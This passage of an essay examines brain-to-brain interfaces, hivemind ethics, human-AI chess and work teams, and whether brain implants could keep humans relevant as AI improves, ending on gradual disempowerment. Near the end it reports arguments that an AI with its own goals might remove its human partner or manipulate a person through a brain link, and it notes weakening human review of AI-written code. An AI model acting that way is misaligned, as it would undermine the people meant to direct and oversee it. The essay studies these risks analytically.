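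A patient's right to decide also has to cover removal. Galvin's distress was a good reason to take her device out even though it was working. Kenneally describes a harder case from a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression. After the operation, one participant felt detached from herself and became suicidal, but she refused to have the implant removed because she thought it might still help. Her doctors judged her incapable of deciding, whereas Gilbert found her emails rational. If the implant was part of her, the doctors needed a stronger reason to override her refusal, but being part of her would not make it safe to leave in.

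An update can change an implant without removing it. Suppose NeuroVista had lowered the risk level at which the light turned red. Leggett would have seen the red light more often, taken more clonazepam and perhaps felt less safe, without knowing why. The company should have asked her first if the device was part of her, because the change would have been close to altering one of her senses. Even if the device was a tool, the company would at least have owed her clear notice. Refusing every update would not have protected her, because the warnings might have become unreliable if the device was never retrained. She could reasonably have agreed in advance to changes that kept the device accurate, while keeping the right to refuse any that altered what the lights meant.

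## Networks that connect one brain to another

Rita Leggett felt that she and her device had become one. Some philosophers think technology could also join several people's minds into a single agent. Researchers have already linked people's brains, but each message so far has carried no more information than a yes or no.

### BrainNet

In 2013 a laboratory at the University of Washington demonstrated the first direct brain-to-brain interface in humans. Rao, Stocco and colleagues tested it with six people in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014). When scalp sensors detected that one person was imagining a movement during a computer game, a magnetic pulse to a second person's motor cortex produced the movement. The second person did not choose to move, so only the first was the relevant agent.

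A later experiment from the same laboratory left the choice to the person at the receiving end. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, put three people in separate rooms to play a simplified Tetris. A falling block would fill a gap at the bottom of the screen only if it was the right way up. Two players, the Senders, could see both the block and the gap. The third, the Receiver, saw only the block but had to decide whether to turn it over. Each round had four steps:

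1. Each Sender looked at one of two flashing lights beside the screen. The light for "rotate" flashed 17 times a second and the light for "do not rotate" 15 times.
2. The visual cortex responds in rhythm with a flashing light. Software compared the strength of the two rhythms at the back of the Sender's head for up to ten seconds and recorded a yes or a no.
3. A magnetic coil sent two pulses into the Receiver's visual cortex, one for each Sender, eight seconds apart for safety. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate". A weak pulse produced no flash, which meant "do not rotate". The screen showed whose answer was arriving.
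4. The Receiver weighed the two answers and made a decision with the same kind of flashing lights.

The block then dropped halfway, the Senders saw what the Receiver had done, and everyone could correct a mistake in a second round. Five groups played 16 trials each. On average they got 13 of the 16 right, or 81.25%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Each pulse carried at most one bit. If every step took its full time, a round lasted about 28 seconds and the Receiver got two bits. That is 0.07 bits per second, compared with about ten for a fast typist.

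The researchers also tested whether Receivers could learn which Sender to trust. In each group, the software picked one Sender at random and made that person's message wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. Everyone saw the result after each trial, so the Receiver could compare it with the flashes. As the game went on, Receivers' decisions increasingly followed the reliable Sender's, but not the unreliable Sender's. The researchers had to pool the five groups to get enough decisions to analyse, so this finding describes Receivers on average.

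Jiang and colleagues also measured how much a Sender's decision revealed about the Receiver's, on a scale from zero to one bit. The reliable Senders averaged 0.336 bits and the unreliable ones 0.051. The researchers estimated the possible error from their small sample at 0.045 bits and called it negligible, but that is nearly as large as the unreliable Senders' average.

The groups performed slightly worse than their reliable Senders did individually, which is unsurprising when one of two advisers is usually wrong. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that linked brains think better than separate ones. The Receiver saw a flash that the players had agreed would mean "rotate", and did not share a Sender's thought.

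Networks linking human brains may not have advanced much since BrainNet. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 survey, still uses BrainNet as its example and treats an "Internet of Brains" as a future concept.

### Animal brains with a joint output

Implanted electrodes allow more ambitious experiments in animals. *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University in which monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm to a target. In the simplest version, a computer decoded a position from each of two monkeys' brains and placed the arm at the average of the two positions.

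In the hardest version, three monkeys moved the arm in three dimensions. Each monkey saw and helped control only two of these dimensions, so two monkeys shared control of each one. Over 11 sessions, their success rate rose from 20% to 78%. The monkeys had already practiced controlling an arm alone for a long time, and the researchers attribute the improvement to better coordination. In one of the pairs, the delay between the two monkeys' reactions fell from 200 milliseconds to about 10.

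Any two of the three monkeys could get the arm to the target if they made larger movements. This complicates the test for a relevant agent. On some trials, the arm might have reached the target no matter which one of the monkeys had stopped trying. No single monkey would then count as relevant, although together they plainly determined the result. The same is true of voters in an election that one candidate wins by a wide margin. So for groups, we also need to ask what would have happened if several members had chosen differently.

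In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) describe these monkeys as connected by a direct brain-to-brain interface, and argue that they acted as a collective without knowing of each other's existence. But nothing stimulated the monkeys' brains. They sat in separate rooms, and their only link was the arm on the screen, which each monkey watched and helped to move.

Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, sent signals into the brains of rats from the same laboratory. The researchers stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch with one of two patterns of pulses, then used a computer to identify the pattern from the rats' neural activity. It was right 74% of the time with four rats and 61% with single rats. Recording from more neurons helps to average out noise, which could explain the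 gain without any shared thinking.

The researchers then passed a pattern from one rat to a second, on to a third and back to the first. It survived all four steps 35% of the time, against 6% by chance. In another experiment, three rats "forecast" rain with 41% accuracy. This figure can't be compared with a coin toss, because a forecast counted as correct only if the computer read three signals correctly, one each for temperature, air pressure and rain. An accuracy of 74% on each would give 41% overall (0.74³ ≈ 0.41). The rats knew nothing about the weather; the computer turned changes in temperature and air pressure into pulses, then applied the researchers' rule that rain becomes more likely when temperature rises and pressure falls.

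### When a network becomes one agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It must also be able to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals.

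List tests whether a group meets these conditions by asking whether we need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does. Economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and the explanation still works when managers leave or disagree. Pedestrians on a street have no common aim. Villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need do have one, but List thinks the agents are still the individual villagers.

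BrainNet resembles the villagers in that we can explain everything it did by what three people saw, wanted and decided. A company with no neural interfaces is a better example of a group agent, so linking brains is neither necessary nor sufficient for making one.

A group agent also needs a way to keep its judgements consistent, and majority voting does not guarantee this. Suppose three people jointly control a rescue robot. They agree that it should enter a damaged building if someone is inside and the floor will hold, and otherwise stay out. They vote as follows:

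| | Is someone inside? | Will the floor hold? | Send the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each person's answers are consistent. The group believes that someone is inside and that the floor will hold, and therefore that the robot should go in, yet it votes to keep the robot out.

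They could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and using the answers to decide the third. The robot would then go in, although two of the three think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question need not match that of most of its members. This doesn't give the group a mind independent of its members, since their votes and the voting rule together still determine the result. But if the three voted only on whether to send the robot, it would stay out, so whoever chooses the rule may decide the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

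Members can also manipulate the rule. If Ben wanted to keep the robot out, he could falsely say that nobody was inside. The majority would then agree with him, and the group would form a false belief. A link like BrainNet's would not stop him, because a Sender who wants to mislead can look at the wrong light.

In a network of people and machines, software might weigh the members' contributions and reach a decision. Lyreskog and colleagues call such a program an Organizer, and it could be a simple algorithm or an advanced AI. They point out that in a large network it might be impossible for anyone to tell how the Organizer reached its decision. An Organizer that kept the network's beliefs and goals consistent could make the network a single agent, but its members might have little influence. If the Organizer would reach the same decision whatever they contributed, the network would still act,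 but the people in it would no longer be relevant agents.

### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), hope for a much closer union than any company has. They distinguish two ways people can be unified. People can share beliefs, goals and plans, as couples and teams already do to some extent. They can also share experiences, so that they literally see or feel the same thing. In the most extreme hivemind, the members dissolve into the whole and no longer have any moral value of their own.

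Danaher and Petersen first argue that we should be open to the idea of a hivemind. They point out that most white men in eighteenth-century Europe probably accepted slavery and thought women should have fewer rights, so our own commitment to the individual may also be a mistake. This is a fair reason for humility, but the moral changes they mention mostly gave individuals more protection, so any trend in moral history is not obviously towards the hivemind.

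They then give four reasons for thinking a hivemind desirable:

- **Intimacy.** People want to be close to each other, and a shared mind would remove the last barrier between them.
- **Achievement.** Large problems already need large teams, and some scientific papers are too complex for any one of their authors to understand fully.
- **Impartiality.** People favour themselves partly because they believe they are deeply separate from others. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that giving up this belief felt like leaving a glass tunnel.
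- **Meaning.** Many people find meaning in belonging to something larger, and a collective could outlive its members.

These reasons support a partial union better than a complete one. If two people became one, neither would have anyone left to be intimate with. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a looser hivemind could keep some individuality, and they doubt that intimacy requires separateness. Teams can solve problems without sharing experiences. Lyreskog and colleagues mention that a hivemind might be as selfish towards outsiders as a person can be. Danaher and Petersen themselves compare dissolving into a hivemind to suicide, because the self would die. Parts of the person's mind might continue, but someone who joined to outlive their body would probably feel cheated by that.

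The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a practical reason to remain individuals. A body can carry out only one plan at a time, so whoever occupies it has to settle on one. Danaher and Petersen answer that technology might remove this need, though it would have to do a lot. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, point out that a merged mind with bodies in two places might be unable to get around in either body.

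No existing technology merges minds. Danaher and Petersen cite Nicolelis's work as proof that signals can pass from one brain to another. In his rat experiments, a computer classified one rat's brain activity and sent a pattern of pulses to the next rat's brain. There is no reason to think the second rat felt what the first had felt. Zohny and Savulescu consider brain-to-brain interfaces far from a complete merger. Lyreskog and colleagues acknowledge that today's tools may give us only connected minds, not collective ones.

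### Consent and leaving

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should be forced into a hivemind. They think members who keep enough individuality should be free to leave. Joining completely could be irreversible, but they argue that anyone who accepts a person's right to choose death should accept this choice too. They advise people to try a moderate form first.

A trial might not settle the matter, though. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that a network could create new desires in its members, who might not know where those desires came from. After a year of partial union, a member's wish to go further might come partly from the others. She could guard against this by disconnecting for a few months before deciding, if the connection had not changed her permanently. BrainNet's players did not have this problem because they could disconnect by taking off a cap.

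### Who is to blame

Suppose two people merge, do something terrible together and then separate. Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether both are responsible, or whether the only responsible agent no longer exists. They tentatively suggest treating a merged mind as one individual only if nobody can untangle it. Otherwise, its members would be responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen.

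The suggestion gives sensible results in simple cases. If a BrainNet Receiver had done harm by following a message that the software had reversed, the Sender would not be to blame, having neither intended the harm nor been able to foresee it. In a network of thousands, however, perhaps nobody could foresee what the network would do. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility themselves, which would help when individuals are not to blame for all of the harm. But a mind formed by a network may have no money left for its victims once its members disconnect, whereas a company can usually pay. The law could require members to buy insurance before they connect.

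Blame may be hard to assign even without a brain link. Lyreskog and colleagues discuss "swarm intelligence" software, which already combines many people's judgements to predict sports results or diagnose pneumonia. A participant may see only a small part of the task and not know why the group reached its answer.

### How many people there are

The closest thing to a natural brain-to-brain link is found in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Zohny and Savulescu write that each twin can report what the other's eyes see and move some of the other's limbs. The twins also say they can talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this. When Tatiana eats something Krista dislikes, Krista reacts to the taste. The twins therefore seem to share sensations but have different preferences,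 which is a good reason to count them as two people.

A deeper merger would make it harder to say how many people there are. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that the answer could depend on the merger's speed. If two people combined all their memories, intentions and character traits overnight, a new person might replace them both, whereas each might survive if the change took many years. They also consider how long the connection lasts, how much control each person keeps and whether each still depends on the other's brain to remember or feel things.

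The members of a large merged mind might also come and go. Lyreskog and colleagues compare such a mind to the ship of Theseus. The Athenians replaced the ship's planks one by one, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Changing membership would also complicate voting. If ten people merged shortly before an election, giving them one vote would disenfranchise nine people who might separate again the next day, while giving them ten would let a single mind vote ten times.

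## Human-computer chess teams and whether people still add anything

Most proposals for keeping up with AI connect a person to a computer rather than to other people's brains, an idea much older than the implants. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree, for example, needs a wasp to pollinate it so that it can reproduce, and the wasp depends on the tree for food.

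Licklider kept a record of his working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of what he called thinking time getting ready to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. He once took several hours to convert the results of six experiments into comparable units, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He therefore wanted computers to do the routine work. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. They would also handle situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for in advance.

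Licklider called this partnership an interim stage and was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little important military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. In chess, the interim stage is already largely over.

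### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a chess program during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that the programs saved both players from tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. The programs therefore helped Topalov more than Kasparov, just as the memory implants gave more help to people who started with weaker memories.

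In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated about 1,700 and 1,400, well below the 2,200 usually needed to be a master. They ran three computers at once and were skilled at choosing which positions the programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

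The tournament is weak evidence that a person and a machine together will beat a machine alone, though many writers have since cited it for that claim. Cramton and Stephen contributed skill in running the engines (as chess programs are called), not an understanding of chess that the engines lacked, and programmers can write much of that skill into the software. The engines of 2005 also had weaknesses that a careful person could spot.

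Mixed teams still seemed to have an edge in 2014. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that they won 53 games in a freestyle event that year, while engines playing alone won 42, though the size of the edge is hard to judge without knowing how many games each side played. Engines have improved greatly since then. The best are rated around 3,600 on the computer lists, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but on a single scale, a player rated 700 points below an opponent would be expected to score fewer than two points in every hundred games.

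Correspondence chess players have days to think and may use engines, but the great majority of games between the top players now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the humans still add anything. If both engines play almost perfectly, a human partner has hardly any chance to change the result, for better or worse. A fair test would match an engine against the same engine on the same hardware with a human partner, over hundreds of games from unbalanced openings. No major tournament has run this test with current engines, so an expert might still add a little, but an amateur who overruled the engine would almost certainly weaken its play.

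### When a partner should not interfere

A human partner can correct many of an engine's mistakes and still make the team worse, which explains why the human contribution disappeared. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 95% of positions. Its partner corrects half of its mistakes but also replaces one in 20 of its good moves with something worse. The team then finds the best move in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 92.75%, of positions, which is less often than the engine would alone.

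In general, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *f* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The person helps only if

(1 − a) c > a f

If the machine is 95% accurate, the person improves the team's play only if the share of the machine's mistakes they correct (*c*) is more than 19 times the share of its good moves they spoil (*f*). At 99%, *c* has to be more than 99 times as large as *f*, so someone who caught half of the mistakes could spoil only about one good move in 200 before making the team worse. The person therefore has to become more discerning as the machine improves, while its remaining mistakes probably become harder to see.

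### The speed of a team

People can also hold a team back simply by being slow. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation is of limited use if the rest takes as long as before. His formula applies to any task that people share with an AI:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

*S* is the overall speed-up, *h* is the share of the original time that the human steps take, and *s* is the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. If a computer had done all of Licklider's preparatory work instantly, he would still have needed the other 15% of his time, so he could have worked at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast.

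Consider a project that takes 100 hours, of which human decisions take 10. If AI does the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, which is a speed-up of 5.3. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below 10 hours. Now give the people an implant that doubles their speed, so that their steps take five hours. The most the team can achieve rises from a tenfold speed-up to a twentyfold one:

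| AI's speed-up of its own steps | Team | Team with implants | AI working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 10 | 20 | No limit |

The last column assumes that the AI can do the human steps equally well. It also leaves out everything else that takes time. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for patients to recover however fast the AI thinks, so in practice an AI working alone would still face limits that don't come from people.

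The table gives some support to augmentation. The implant makes the team 36% faster when AI speeds up its own steps tenfold, and almost twice as fast when AI speeds them up a thousandfold, so its value to an employer would grow as AI improved. But the team still falls further behind an AI working alone. With implants, it takes about 1.4 times as long as the AI at the tenfold speedup and 51 times as long at the thousandfold speedup.

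An organisation can also raise the limit without surgery, by asking people to make fewer decisions. Halving the number of decisions they make saves as much time as doubling the speed at which they make them. Reducing their share to one hour in the original hundred would raise the limit to 100. An organisation in a hurry will therefore be tempted to consult people less often.

### Experiments on people working with AI

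A slow partner may be worth having if the work is better. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared human-AI teams with people working alone, to see whether AI helps people, and with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They call it synergy when a team outperforms the better of the two.

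Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between experiments with different scoring. They did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, as expected from the arithmetic about overruling an engine. But most of the AI systems in these experiments were simple by present standards, and many only offered a classification or a prediction.

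The same researchers now keep a running update that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that teams scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone across 1,955 results from 420 papers. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average team would outperform about 70% of people working without AI. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone. In those, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

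Teams did somewhat better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, since a person with a separate job has fewer chances to spoil the AI's work. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the AI models in them must be well behind those now in use. AI agents carried out nearly the whole review, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

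The 0.53 measures how much AI improves a person's performance, so it isn't evidence that people still add anything to an AI. Testing that requires comparing the team with the AI alone, which few of the experiments allow.

### What mathematicians and programmers still do

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest layout of cable joining a group of towns. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to find one in time proportional to the size of the network without relying on random choices. The three wrote that an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking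 wine in my kitchen*. They then verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

Licklider wanted people to form the hypotheses and computers to work through the consequences. Here the AI came up with the ideas, and people tidied up its work and judged the result. Software is taking over even the judging, because AI companies now often publish proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line.

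OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026 shows how slow the human steps in mathematics have become compared with the AI's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the release in "The Mathocalypse", a post in his *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* (2026). OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, and the model used roughly three hours of computing for each one it solved. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on that conjecture since about 2009. She spent several weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand the proof, working with other experts and the AI, before giving talks to explain it.

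Her understanding is valuable in itself. Aaronson expects that people who grasp the new ideas will find further uses for them, but he concedes that this could be left to AI as well. The human steps are already optional in such cases if the aim is just a correct theorem. But nobody can understand mathematics on another person's behalf, so if the aim is for people to understand it, an implant that helped them learn faster would be very valuable.

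People still choose the problem, though this may not take much skill. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, observes that the person prompting the AI increasingly often needs no special expertise. He also stresses that AI's abilities are uneven. It does much worse at work that depends on taste, scarce data or dealing with the physical world, and most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), the cryptographer Amit Sahai recalls fellow students who gave up mathematics because they understood new ideas too slowly, and predicts that all of his colleagues will soon know how that feels.

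Programming shows what happens to the work people still do when output grows. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. It counted pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 pull requests per developer had nearly doubled, and the company was labelling about 90% of them as AI-authored.

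Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, so other firms may see smaller gains.

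The flat error rate doesn't show whether the reviewers still mattered. Reviewers have real influence only if they would have stopped a bad change, but those who would have and those who approve everything leave the same record, an approval without comment. Planting faulty changes and counting how many each reviewer catches could distinguish them.

Other studies find that people are moving from checking code to checking automated reviews of it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review, and 89% checked whether comments an AI had posted were valid. The study doesn't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that develop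 AI. Human review generally declined as signs of automation increased, and people were less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor instead of by change, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

### Why augmentation may not keep pace

Nick Bostrom argued against relying on brain implants in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before Neuralink existed. He thought that healthy people could get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body, without the risks of surgery. He also argued that sending more data into the brain would do little for thought unless the parts that interpret it improved too. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so an implant would have to replace most of what the brain does. That would amount to building an artificial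 general intelligence, and engineers who could build one would have no reason to implant it.

The argument creates a difficulty for any implant meant to match AI. If the implant does only a small part of the thinking, the person's brain still limits its speed. If it does nearly all of it, speed is no longer a problem, but it is hard to see what the person contributes. An implant between these extremes could still be very useful. It would make someone a better thinker than other people, but not a match for an AI that kept improving.

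In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav notes that Bostrom was discussing whether implants could produce a superintelligence, not whether they could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. But niplav is sceptical about this use of implants too, because most proposals for merging with AI seem to amount to faster interaction with a computer. An implant that doubled people's speed at supervising AI would give them a fixed advantage, which they would lose once the AI became twice as fast or capable.

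How long the advantage lasted would depend on how fast AI improved. If AI doubled in speed every year, an implant that doubled human speed would extend the advantage by one year. One that made people ten times as fast would extend it by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years. To keep pace indefinitely, people would need an implant that improved as fast as AI did. Bostrom's difficulty would then arise again, because more and more of the thinking would take place in the device.

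Niplav's other main argument is that the weaker partner limits what a human-AI team can do. While the AI is worse than people at a task, improving it improves the team. Once it is better than people at most of the task, the people become the limit, and teams may lose out to AI systems that work without them. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation similarly predicted that people might be useful in brain-machine systems at first, but that there would be less reason to include them as the technology improved. Chess followed this pattern within about 20 years of the match in León.

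An AI with goals of its own would have another reason to remove its human partner, who might interfere with those goals. niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI were already aligned or pursued its goals less single-mindedly. A person might also be easier to manipulate if the AI could stimulate their brain directly.

niplav also lists several points on the other side. A person with an implant might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and object to a bad plan in time. People might also hold more ideas in mind at once, or take charge of long-term planning while the AI handled the details. After weighing these points, niplav valued implant research perhaps one and a half times as highly as before, but still saw no sign that implants would speed up safety work more than they sped up the development of more powerful AI.

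### The cyborg horse and the way out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make the same case with an analogy. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for their book on the subject, they imagine someone in 1908 trying to build a cyborg horse that could compete with Ford's Model T. They accept that such a horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but they argue that nobody would have built it before the car arrived, or at around the same time, even with a 20-year head start. Engineers can design a machine from scratch, whereas someone improving an animal has to work with a body they did not design and only partly understand.

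They expect the gap to grow even if implants succeed. Someone who could download experiences and control ten computers by thought would still be competing with an AI that did the same thing ten thousand times faster with a million computers. If scientists learned how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before anyone finished a working implant.

The analogy is persuasive about performance but less so about control, because people drove the car and had no need to outrun it. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh uses a similar image for the opposite purpose in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), arguing that it is fine to travel faster than we can run, but not faster than we can steer. Unlike a car, an AI agent forms plans, so steering it also requires that it accept direction.

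Yudkowsky and Soares still favour making people smarter. They hope that augmented people could help humanity find a way out of its predicament, even though such people could never compete with a superintelligence. These positions are consistent. AI that keeps improving would soon overtake people with a fixed boost in ability, but finding a way out might mean solving a particular problem once, such as how to make an AI reliably safe. Someone twice as good at research might solve it when others could not.

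This hope depends on having enough time. No experiment has yet made healthy people reason better with an implant, and researchers would have to develop one, test it and then wait for its users to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research. Their plan relies mainly on the halt, which would give the smarter people time to work. niplav also raises the risk that companies would give the implants to engineers trying to build more powerful AI, which would shorten the time available.

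### Ball's case for fusion

The policy writer Dean Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI. In *Humanity's Next Leap* (early 2024), he compares AI to writing. Before people could write, they could hardly follow a long chain of reasoning because they couldn't look back at their earlier thoughts. Writing changed what a mind could do, and Ball expects AI to do the same. Each person would have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company with ten employees, then a hundred, then a thousand. People's achievements would depend less on their technical skills than on the number and quality of their goals.

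Ball suspects that people would struggle to keep control of a world that moved so fast, and would need a much closer connection with their machines. He mostly has in mind devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that can read brain activity. An AI with access to that activity might understand what someone wanted to say in an essay better than they could express it. It might also learn from tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but cannot explain. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace, but thinks they may well lose their primacy if they don't try.

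The comparison with writing supports the claim that a tool can transform thought. It gives less reason to expect that people will stay in charge, because a written page cannot decide what to write next. Even a chief executive keeps her position only while the owners believe she does the job better than the alternatives would. In Ball's essay example, the writer might recognise every idea as his own and still have decided very little. Shared control raised the same difficulty for speech implants.

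Part of Ball's argument still holds despite the calculation about speed. He needs people only to give their thousand assistants worthwhile goals, which may take very few bits; they don't have to match the assistants' output. A device that helped people notice what they wanted, or see that an assistant had misunderstood them, would be useful even if it didn't narrow the speed gap. Ball worries most that people may be unable to refuse, because he doubts that market forces alone would leave them the choice.

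### Ownership, law and the setting of goals

Many people doubt that human relevance depends on ability at all. Shareholders own companies they could not run, and retired people keep their votes and savings. On this view, people could own the AI systems and live on the income. The law could reserve important decisions for them, and AI would pursue the goals they set. Loh even expects a shortage of people with the skills to keep AI under control, because every industry will need them.

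A better reply than promising faster brains is that people can still decide what the machines work on, even if they add nothing to the quality of a chess move or a proof. They would then remain relevant agents, provided they kept that role when AI did nearly all the work.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their institutions even if no AI seizes power or disobeys. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want. Formal means of control, such as voting, may also weaken, because they have been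 supported by institutions' dependence on people.

Ownership is the most robust of the three protections, but it can weaken without theft. Suppose, as an invented example, that people direct 80% of an economy's spending and AI-run businesses direct the other 20%, which they reinvest. If human spending grows by 3% a year and the businesses' spending by 10%, then after 30 years people will spend 2.4 times as much as before, but their share of the total will have fallen from 80% to about 36%. If people owned the businesses, they could in principle take the profits out. But owners who left their AI managers alone would tend to grow richer than owners who interfered, because interfering would tend to make decisions worse, as it does when an amateur overrules a chess engine. After a few decades, most of the wealth might therefore belong to people who had stopped making decisions about it.

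Ownership also depends on law, since a share certificate has value only if courts will enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that could fund itself from AI to one funded by oil, which can often ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend much on their taxes. Replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems would remove another check on government, because these systems could not strike or refuse to fire on a crowd unless someone had designed them to.

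Setting goals seems the hardest role to take from people, because only they can say what they want. But what they want depends on what they read, watch and hear, and AI may produce most of that. People might still give instructions that AI systems faithfully carry out, but other AI systems would have shaped the wishes behind them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce each other. For instance, businesses that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, then pay for the media that make those laws popular.

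The argument shows that the protections could fail, but it is weaker as a forecast that they will. Retired people, disabled people and children have kept their rights in many countries although they produce little. This is some evidence that institutions respond to more than economic usefulness, although these groups live among workers and voters who care about them. AI could also strengthen people's position. For example, an honest AI adviser could read every bill before a parliament and tell each citizen how it would affect them. Because the process would be gradual, people could also notice it and respond while they still had the power to.

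The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), describes a recent debate about what people should do if they built an aligned superintelligence. Many participants opposed handing the future over to it, but a lot of them also recognised that the pressure to do so would be very strong and that the known alternatives looked worse in one way or another. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but he objects that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan".

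Some of the pressure comes from speed. If a country required a person to approve every important decision in the 100-hour project described earlier, and this took ten hours, its companies could never do the work more than ten times as fast as before, or 20 times with implants. Companies in a country without the rule could go much faster. A government might reasonably accept this limit to keep people in control, but it would find this much easier if its rivals had agreed to do the same.

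## Chile's neurorights law and the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people

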